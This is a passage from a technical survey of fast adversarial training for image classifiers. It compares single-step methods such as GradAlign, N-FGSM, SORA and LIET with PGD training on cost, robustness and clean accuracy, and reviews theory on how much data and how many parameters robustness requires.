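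Pan used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. When the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%.

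Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the training loss. Pan argues that the loss is almost flat in the direction of the collapse, so the weights can drift that way at random and gradient descent does not correct them. The average of the weights moves much more slowly because random movements partly cancel. Pan presents this argument informally and does not prove it for real networks.

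The path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss suggests. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.6. With ten classes, the loss then ranges only from about 1.4 for perfect predictions to 2.3 for uniform guesses, so a 7.5% change covers roughly a sixth of the range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy jump from 43.5% to 86.7%, which suggests that collapse can lower the training loss considerably. If so, training would push the weights towards collapse, and random drift would be only part of the cause.

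An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports Pan's point about the lack of a restoring force. They trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch and then resumed single-step training. This restored robustness for a while, but they report that collapse tends to return. The networks therefore left the collapsed state easily, but single-step training did not reliably keep them out of it.

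The papers also disagree about where in the network the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large individual weights in collapsed networks. Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most and reset them to their values before the collapse, but this raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the original 40.9%. Both findings can be right if the large weights are spread thinly over many layers. Deep networks do not seem to have an equivalent of the single faulty filter in the four-filter network.

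### GradAlign: penalising non-linearity

The most direct repair is to add gradient alignment to the training objective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, updates the network like this:

1. Compute the pixel gradient at the clean picture and at a copy with random noise.
2. Calculate 1 minus the cosine between the two gradients.
3. Build the FGSM example and compute its loss.
4. Add the result of item 2, multiplied by a weight λ, to that loss.
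5. Update the network's weights to lower the sum.

Item 5 is slow because its penalty is made of gradients. Finding how the weights affect the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient calculation, which is called double backpropagation. On a V100 graphics card, GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM training. That makes the total multiplier about 6, the same as for PGD-5 on the K + 1 count, and removes most of the saving over PGD-7.

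In CIFAR-10 experiments, GradAlign prevented collapse at every radius up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255, whereas a random start stopped working at 10/255. Even PGD-2 collapsed at larger radii, but adding GradAlign prevented this at 16/255.

GradAlign did worse in later tests. Zhao and colleagues saw it collapse in all three of their runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Their results may conflict with the earlier CIFAR-10 results because the two groups used different training settings. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of bowel tissue, and the best accuracy under PGD-10 was 8.7%.

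### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues avoided the second differentiation altogether. They noticed that clipping makes noise and attack compete for the same allowance. If the noise has already moved a pixel value close to the limit, clipping removes part of the gradient step, and the final perturbation is closer to pure noise. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training picture and attacks from there:

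1. Add random noise between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the pixel gradient at the noisy picture.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, without clipping the total change back to ε.
4. Update the weights on the result.

N-FGSM's training images can differ from the originals by up to 3ε, although tests still use ε. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and noise that was too weak let the collapse return. N-FGSM needs the same number of passes as FGSM and about a third of GradAlign's computation. It matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

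Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's raw class scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment term and keep only the noise, provided they added it to the image and not to the perturbation, so noise alone apparently gives much of the benefit of double backpropagation.

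N-FGSM's standard settings do not work on every dataset. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Halving the gradient step fixed this, giving 37.1% accuracy under PGD-10, but the same change lowered PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. A developer would have to tune the settings for each new dataset, and several trial runs can use more compute than one run of PGD training.

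### SORA: choosing the step from gradients already computed

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed trying several fractions of the full step and training on the one that fooled the network most. This requires a forward pass for each fraction, and de Jorge and colleagues found that the method still collapsed in some settings. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, instead estimates a good step length from the curvature of the loss.

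Let p be the sign of the pixel gradient g, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Along the direction p, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the loss curves downwards in this direction, it peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would take far too long, but the gradient g′ at the perturbed picture reveals the same curvature, because p · g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α pᵀHp. Substituting this gives

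α* = α / (1 − r), with r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the gradient has not changed, r is 1 and the step doesn't need to be shortened. As the loss curves, r and α* both fall. The backward pass for the weight update also produces the pixel gradient g′ with almost no extra computation, as in free training.

SORA handles each batch as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε, and compute the pixel gradient.
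2. Move every pixel value in the direction of the gradient's sign by a random length between 0 and α*, without clipping to the radius.
3. Update the weights on the result, and keep the pixel gradient g′ from the same backward pass.
4. Update a running average of r, and use it to set α* for the next batch.

In practice, the method replaces α in the numerator with a constant and caps α* at 2ε, so that the average step at the cap is ε. The estimate is always one batch old. Teymourian and colleagues consider this acceptable because the weights change little in one update and collapse affects all images together.

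The repairs were tested with an 18-layer residual network at a radius of 8/255, and accuracy was measured under AutoAttack. The multipliers here follow the K + 1 rule, except GradAlign's, which comes from its measured slowdown.

| Training | Multiplier per update | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 42.5% | 0.8% |
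| N-FGSM | 2 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 46.2% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so adapting it had almost no effect and the method was effectively another form of noisy training. On PathMNIST, the step changed constantly, and SORA was the only method with a multiplier of 2 that kept substantial robustness. It still trailed PGD-2 by five points and PGD-10 by fifteen.

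The PathMNIST result is also less independent than the others, because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose the two constants that control the adaptation. Raising one of them from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images they did not tune for, SORA reached 47.1% under AutoAttack at a radius of 3/255. N-FGSM also did not collapse on that dataset, and it reached 48.2%.

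### Repairing the weights

Both weight-based explanations led to repairs that do not change the attack. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that rises steeply for weights far larger than the average in their layer. With it, random-start training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 stayed stable in all three runs, while an ordinary penalty on all large weights did not prevent the collapse. Adding the new penalty to ordinary training lengthened a run only from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes.

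Pan's repair replaces drifting weights with their running average:

1. After each update, multiply the running average by 0.9995 and add 0.0005 times the current weights.
2. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out pictures.
3. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, copy the running average into the network.
4. Allow at least three epochs between resets, and no more than five resets in total.

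The 8-point threshold lies between the drops seen in healthy training and those seen at the start of a collapse. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of each collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

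Pan's protocol already includes the check in item 2, so the reset adds no passes. For a developer who would otherwise skip the check, the reset increases the computation of a single-step epoch by roughly 5% to 10%.

The reset also depends on a particular training method, which combines a single-step attack with two penalties on differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. These penalties require a third forward pass. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to below 8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two averaged 50.7%. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and the average was 50.45%, almost equal to that of PGD training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest single-step methods that need only two forward passes.

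These four runs provide little direct evidence about the reset, because it acted in only one of them and the other three did not collapse without it. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A control experiment gives some further support. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, chosen with knowledge of when the run would fail, also rescued the one run in which the reset had acted, with a final accuracy of 50.0%.

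Pan also reports that the strengths of the two penalties had to be found separately for each dataset, and that plain FGSM training gained little, reaching only 38.3%, because its running average drifts along with the weights. In one collapsed run, accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 stayed at 59%, while accuracy on test images under a 50-step attack fell to 25.6%. Pan knows of no check on held-out images that would have caught this failure.

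### Prevented or only made rarer?

For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, developers can now prevent the collapse with almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues trained four kinds of residual network with N-FGSM and SORA, using three seeds each, and every combination averaged about 44% or 45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, single-step training may need little repair at the usual radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even with plain FGSM, though FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255.

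In other settings, the repairs have made collapse rarer but have not ruled it out. The theory does not predict which combinations of dataset, network and perturbation radius will lead to collapse, and methods that looked safe on CIFAR-10 failed on PathMNIST with their recommended settings.

An occasional collapse adds little training time if the developer notices it early. Pan's training method without the reset failed in half its runs, so a developer who discovered each failure only at the end would need two runs on average to get one good network. Those two runs would take about 2.1 hours, the same as PGD training. Checking after every epoch and stopping failing runs around epoch 20 of 100 would cut the average to about 1.3 hours.

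When a method fails on a dataset every time, repeating the run does not help, and a second attack step may be the simplest repair. On PathMNIST, PGD-2 needed 50% more computation than SORA and was more robust, although PGD-2 can also collapse at large radii.

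## How much robustness and accuracy the cheap methods give up, 2022 to 2026

A single-step run that avoids collapse may still produce a less robust network than PGD training would. Published scores are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own network, schedule and data. To remove those differences, Pan and Yao used a single codebase for every method in their FastAT Benchmark and trained every network for 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and no extra data. They used an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures in 200 classes. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

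### Ten methods under the same conditions

These are the CIFAR-10 results for ten of the methods. The speed column is the training time of PGD with weight averaging divided by the training time of each method.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds | Speed | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1 | 1.39 |
| PGD, no averaging | 85.4% | 44.33% | 6,954 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
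| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10% | 2,937 | 2.4 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99% | 2,605 | 2.7 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.89% | 2,647 | 2.7 | 2.54 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.64% | 1,824 | 3.9 | 1.95 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 47.99% | 5,612 | 1.3 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77% | 1,941 | 3.6 | 1.39 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.34% | 1,979 | 3.6 | 1.40 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.09% | 1,902 | 3.7 | 1.39 |

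Four single-step methods are new here. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for neighbouring images. LIET is meant to prevent collapse by removing label information during training. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in the run. FGSM-RS-CS combines the random start with measures that make training converge more smoothly.

NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI all came within 0.6 points of averaged PGD in about 40% of its time. The weight-drift method of the previous section, at 50.45%, belongs in the same group. FGSM-RS-CS scored 1.9 points lower than averaged PGD and took about a quarter of the time. GradAlign saved only a fifth of the time and was no more robust than N-FGSM, given how much both varied between seeds.

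Pan and Yao did not time ordinary training, but the counting rules give an estimate of how the methods compare with it. If N-FGSM takes 1.67 to 2 times as long as ordinary training, then LIET takes 2.2 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary training, and averaged PGD takes 6 to 7.2 times as long.

They also do not state how many attack steps their PGD baseline uses. The baseline took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which implies six steps by the K + 1 rule and about seven by the lower count. Ten steps would have taken 4.6 to 5.5 times as long as FGSM. The baseline is therefore probably seven-step PGD, and a ten-step baseline might have been slightly harder to match.

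The testers were not entirely neutral, because Pan and Yao had developed LIET with two colleagues. They have published their code and settings, so others can check the result.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The harder datasets separate the methods more clearly:

| Method | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet seconds | Tiny-ImageNet memory, GB |
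|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 57.6% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 19.8% | 28,573 | 4.6 |
| PGD, no averaging | 59.1% | 21.4% | 51.4% | 17.0% | 28,575 | 4.5 |
| NuAT | 52.6% | 14.4% | 26.6% | 10.2% | 15,309 | 6.6 |
| LIET | 50.5% | 26.6% | 44.8% | 19.9% | 11,463 | 4.6 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.6% | 26.3% | 47.9% | 19.6% | 11,200 | 18.6 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.8% | 26.2% | 43.6% | 18.7% | 10,000 | 6.6 |
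| GradAlign | 54.6% | 25.4% | 45.4% | 17.9% | 35,944 | 6.8 |
| N-FGSM | 53.2% | 24.9% | 47.5% | 18.8% | 8,163 | 4.6 |
| Free training | 49.0% | 21.8% | 36.1% | 13.5% | 8,293 | 4.6 |
| FGSM, random start | 49.0% | 21.4% | 43.9% | 16.3% | 8,129 | 4.6 |

LIET again matched averaged PGD in robust accuracy, and its 0.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the variation between seeds. But its clean accuracy was lower, by 7.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI stayed within about a point of averaged PGD on all four accuracies, but it used four times as much memory as the baseline on Tiny-ImageNet.

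NuAT, the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, fell far behind on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What weight averaging adds

Weight averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Training time rose by 1%, 4% and 0%, respectively. Pan and Yao used a decay rate of 0.9995, so the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

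On CIFAR-10, the gain from weight averaging is more than ten times the gap between PGD training with averaging and the best single-step methods. A comparison that used averaging for LIET but not for PGD training would show LIET as 5.7 points more robust, although the two are about equal when both use it. Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method, so the row for PGD without it must be a deliberate exception.

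Some of the six points that averaging adds may come from undoing robust overfitting. De Jorge and colleagues trained a similar network with PGD-10 for 30 epochs, and it scored 51.3% under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. In the benchmark, the PGD network scored 46.3% under 50 steps without averaging and 54.2% with it. Averaging may therefore add closer to three points than six over a well-timed PGD run.

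Weight averaging may also improve robustness much less on large photographs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* and saw little or no effect on robustness.

### Methods that look better under PGD

The choice of test changes the ranking. These are CIFAR-10 scores from the benchmark under 50-step PGD and under AutoAttack:

| Method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference |
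|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no averaging | 46.3% | 44.3% | 2.0 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5% | 3.7 |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% | 5.3 |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 13.1 |
| ELLE | 47.2% | 32.5% | 14.7 |

LIET scores 1.8 points higher than averaged PGD under PGD-50 but half a point lower under AutoAttack. SSAT (Kim, Lee and Lee), which tries several step lengths, scores about the same as N-FGSM under PGD but more than nine points lower under AutoAttack.

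ELLE, which adds a penalty to keep the loss locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. No method in the benchmark averaged much above 50%, so a spread that wide implies that one run ended near 3% and the other two near 47%. If the same run was the outlier under the weaker attacks, similar arithmetic puts its accuracy at about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so a test with ten-step PGD would not have revealed the failure.

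### The gap grows with the radius

Most of these comparisons use one radius, but single-step training is least reliable at large radii. De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with PGD-10 training at radii up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, the house-number dataset. They tested the trained models using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, N-FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | Gap | SVHN, N-FGSM | SVHN, PGD-10 | Gap |
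|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.0 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 0.5 |
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 1.2 | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.2 |
| 8/255 | 48.1% | 51.3% | 3.2 | 45.6% | 54.0% | 8.3 |
| 12/255 | 36.4% | 39.9% | 3.5 | 26.1% | 37.7% | 11.5 |
| 16/255 | 27.7% | 32.2% | 4.6 | | | |

At a radius of 2/255, PGD-10's nine extra attack steps barely improved robust accuracy. At the largest radii, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 14% lower than PGD-10's on CIFAR-10 and 31% lower on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only about two points at 8/255 and hardly grew at larger radii. With a wider network, the gap reached 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues expected some gap, because the number of possible perturbations grows very fast with the radius and an attack with more steps can search them more thoroughly.

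The reported tenfold difference in compute between PGD-10 and N-FGSM applies only to the attack. With the weight update included, PGD-10 takes 11 passes and N-FGSM takes 2, a ratio of 5.5.

Two less compute-intensive changes recovered part of the loss. Adding a second attack step (PGD-2) closed nearly half the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 12/255, but PGD-2 began to collapse at 14/255. Adding a penalty from GAT, a method that trains with guided adversarial examples, to N-FGSM gave 51.8% accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255, slightly above PGD-10, but 27.9% at 16/255, well below it. The small lead at 8/255 could be a small loss under AutoAttack, since GAT scored 4.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50 in the FastAT Benchmark.

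### Costs that the timings leave out

A published training time covers one successful run and leaves out the search for its settings. By the FastAT timings, a search that takes three runs of LIET or four of N-FGSM lasts longer than one run of averaged PGD. PGD training needs tuning too, but a poor setting usually lowers robustness by only a few points, while in single-step training it can eliminate nearly all of it.

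N-FGSM needs less tuning than most single-step methods. Its default settings worked in most of de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, but they had to change the noise or the step size at some of the larger radii. On ImageNet, they improved it with a learning-rate schedule they found by accident while debugging. GradAlign needed a different penalty weight at every radius, and for the wide network on SVHN they found no weight that worked well at 6/255 or above. Tuning with short trial runs is risky because a collapse can come late in training. GradAlign's standard weight worked for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, but de Jorge and colleagues had to triple it for the longer schedule.

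Some methods also need more than one run. FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a careful developer would train several networks and keep the best. Three runs take 81% as long as one averaged PGD run and would probably still produce a weaker network.

The benchmark makes collapse look milder than it is. Pan and Yao kept the weights from whichever point in training had the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapsed halfway gets the score it had before the collapse. Without this monitoring, a developer would be left with the collapsed network. The choice of weights probably explains why plain FGSM has 37.3% robust accuracy in their results instead of zero. Its clean accuracy of 69% also fits a network from early in training, and Wong and colleagues got similar figures when they stopped FGSM training just before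 it failed.

Monitoring with PGD takes little time, but the ELLE run suggests that ten steps are not always enough. AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch. On 1,000 images, its two PGD variants can take a million gradient steps, about a tenth of the passes in a 100-epoch N-FGSM run on CIFAR-10. One such check at the end of training is practical, but a check after each of the 100 epochs could take about ten times as much computation as the training.

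Memory can rule out a method. FGSM-PGI's extra 14 GB on Tiny-ImageNet probably holds information saved for each training image, which would grow with the dataset. Saving one number per colour value for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 770 GB at standard precision. That is far more than one graphics card holds, although a program could store the data elsewhere or more compactly.

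### Attack steps in recent ImageNet training

By 2023, long attacks had gone out of use in adversarial training on ImageNet. The robust networks that Singh and colleagues compared were all trained with one to three attack steps, whereas Xie and colleagues used thirty in 2018. Under the two counting rules, two steps multiply the computation per update by 2.3 to 3, and three steps by 3 to 4.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the number of steps matters. Most of their runs used either ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with about 29 million weights, or a version that replaces the usual first layer with a "ConvStem", a pair of small overlapping convolutions. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255. One forward and one backward pass together count as one pass here.

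| Network | Attack steps | Epochs | Passes per picture | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, earlier recipe | 1 | 110 | 220 | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2 | 50 | 150 | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 1 | 50 | 100 | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 2 | 50 | 150 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 2 | 300 | 900 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

With everything else equal, training with one attack step instead of two lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points and needed a third fewer passes. This gap is close to the 1.2-point gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, so the small radius may be one reason short attacks work well on ImageNet. A third step added 0.7 points to this network and only 0.14 to a larger one.

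Other parts of the recipe mattered more. Starting from an ordinarily trained network added 4.5 points to plain ConvNeXt-T, and heavy data augmentation, which crops, mixes and distorts the training images, added another 4.9. Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added two points but took six times as many passes, so adding a second attack step took fewer passes per point gained. The pass counts exclude the ordinary training that came first. For the ConvStem networks, that training included at least 100 epochs, which took at least as many passes as the whole single-step adversarial run.

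Single-step training has therefore come close to two-step training on ImageNet in only one comparison, which used a small network and a short schedule. De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM on ImageNet only with other single-step methods. The best single-step network in the tables of Singh and colleagues reached 47.6% with 104 million weights. Their own ConvNeXt-B, trained with two steps, reached 54.3% with 89 million weights, but it also had a different design and a better recipe.

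The largest networks are trained with three attack steps. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists three-step training for its two most robust entries, a Swin-L transformer at 59.6% and a ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem at 59.4%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares highly robust classifiers with human judgements. Its four main networks were all trained with three-step PGD, three of them for 300 epochs. The strongest, a Swin-L, had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

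### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and papers on robustness rarely say how many more. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for all 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The answer depends heavily on which ordinary network serves as the reference. These are average losses in percentage points:

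| Dataset and radius | Robust networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

About half the apparent accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and a third on CIFAR-10, comes from comparing robust networks with standard networks that have better architectures. The last column gives the fairest comparison, though Bunzel had an exact match for only 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks and 10 of the CIFAR-100 ones. The CIFAR-10 average agrees with the 7.9-point loss that Mądry and colleagues found when they trained one architecture on the same data with and without adversarial training.

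The effect of extra training data is harder to separate out. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks used additional data, which tends to raise clean accuracy, so the averages probably understate the loss for networks trained on the standard set alone. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust networks used no extra data, so the 8.5-point loss there is the cleaner estimate. Bunzel also tried to exclude ordinary networks trained on extra data, but the leaderboard labels he relied on are not reliable. After the exclusion, the best ImageNet reference was still CoCa, at 91.0%, which had trained on billions of captioned pictures. The comparison also doesn't control for training recipe, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and code collections.

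Bunzel did not group the networks by number of attack steps, but the FastAT results allow a rough comparison. Bunzel gives 93.0% accuracy for an ordinary 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Compared with that, averaged PGD loses 10.7 points, LIET 12.3 and N-FGSM 14.4. LIET and N-FGSM, which need less computation, therefore lose about two to four points more clean accuracy than averaged PGD. Singh and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 71.0% after single-step training and 69.1% after two-step training. Their single-step attack stayed within the radius, whereas N-FGSM trains on pictures altered by up to three times the radius, which may explain part of its larger loss.

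## The cost of more data and larger models, 2018 to 2026

The comparisons of fast methods used each dataset's standard training images. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks train on thousands of times as many images and are far larger than the networks in those comparisons. The extra data and larger networks would add computation even if the attack took none. Some theorists have tried to prove that these increases are unavoidable, while other researchers have measured how much each one improves robustness.

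### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough for exact proofs. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and every example is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here θ* is a fixed list of numbers whose typical size is 1, g is random noise from a normal distribution, and σ is the strength of the noise. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but a classifier that adds up the evidence from all d coordinates can still tell the classes apart.

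In this model, one example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Robust learning can take many more examples. The number that is enough grows as ε²√d when an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing against this attacker.

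The square root comes from noise in the learned weights. An attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise of size σ, so the attacker can lower the score by about εσd, while the true signal contributes only d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The signal then exceeds the attacker's reduction once n is larger than roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

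CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 colour values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. This figure is only a rough scale for the gap, because the theorem contains unspecified constants. A direct calculation for the averaging classifier gives smaller numbers. Suppose every entry of θ* is 1 or −1 and σ is 4.8, the level at which one example gives an ordinary error of about 1%. A robust error of 1% then requires 5 examples at ε = 1/4 and 14 at ε = 1/2. Under the theorem, one example is enough even for robust learning when the radius is below about 0.034. These radii are measured relative to the entries of θ*, so they do not correspond to a pixel radius such as 8/255.

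The lower bound is even weaker at this dimension. With σ = 4.8, its exact form rules out nothing at either radius, even for a learner with a single example. The theorem proves that the gap grows without limit as the dimension rises, but not that CIFAR-10 has too few images.

The experimental evidence for a data shortage is better. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. They also trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and reaching a given robust accuracy always took considerably more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

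The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can learn robustly from one example. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, again need many more examples. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the data it needed. The same layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

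The extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model a learner needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does, provided it also has enough unlabelled examples. Their method for real networks, robust self-training, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.
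2. Use it to label the unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (2019) added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 from its source collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Robust accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a TRADES network trained on the standard images, and clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. On SVHN, replacing the labels predicted by a classifier with the true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

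Even with more data, training still needed adversarial examples. Ordinary self-training on the same enlarged CIFAR-10 set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

### How many parameters a smooth network needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on network size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that causes it. A small constant means that small perturbations can have only small effects. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise would allow an honest prediction to, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

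√(nd / p)

A network needs about n parameters to fit n examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the input dimension. A network that fits them with only nd/100 parameters must somewhere be at least about ten times as steep as the smooth fit.

The proof uses the fact that many high-dimensional distributions satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², it is unlikely that any of them fits.

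For the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10, a common choice in this field, has only 36 million parameters, but larger networks such as WideResNet-70-16, with about 267 million, already meet the requirement. The true requirement may also be much lower, since real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of one to ten million parameters. In experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

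Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robust networks had 100 million to one billion. They called this reasoning highly speculative. Their estimate assumes 14 million images, and using the usual training set of 1.28 million would lower it to between one and ten billion parameters. Far smaller networks have since reached partial robustness, such as the 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues.

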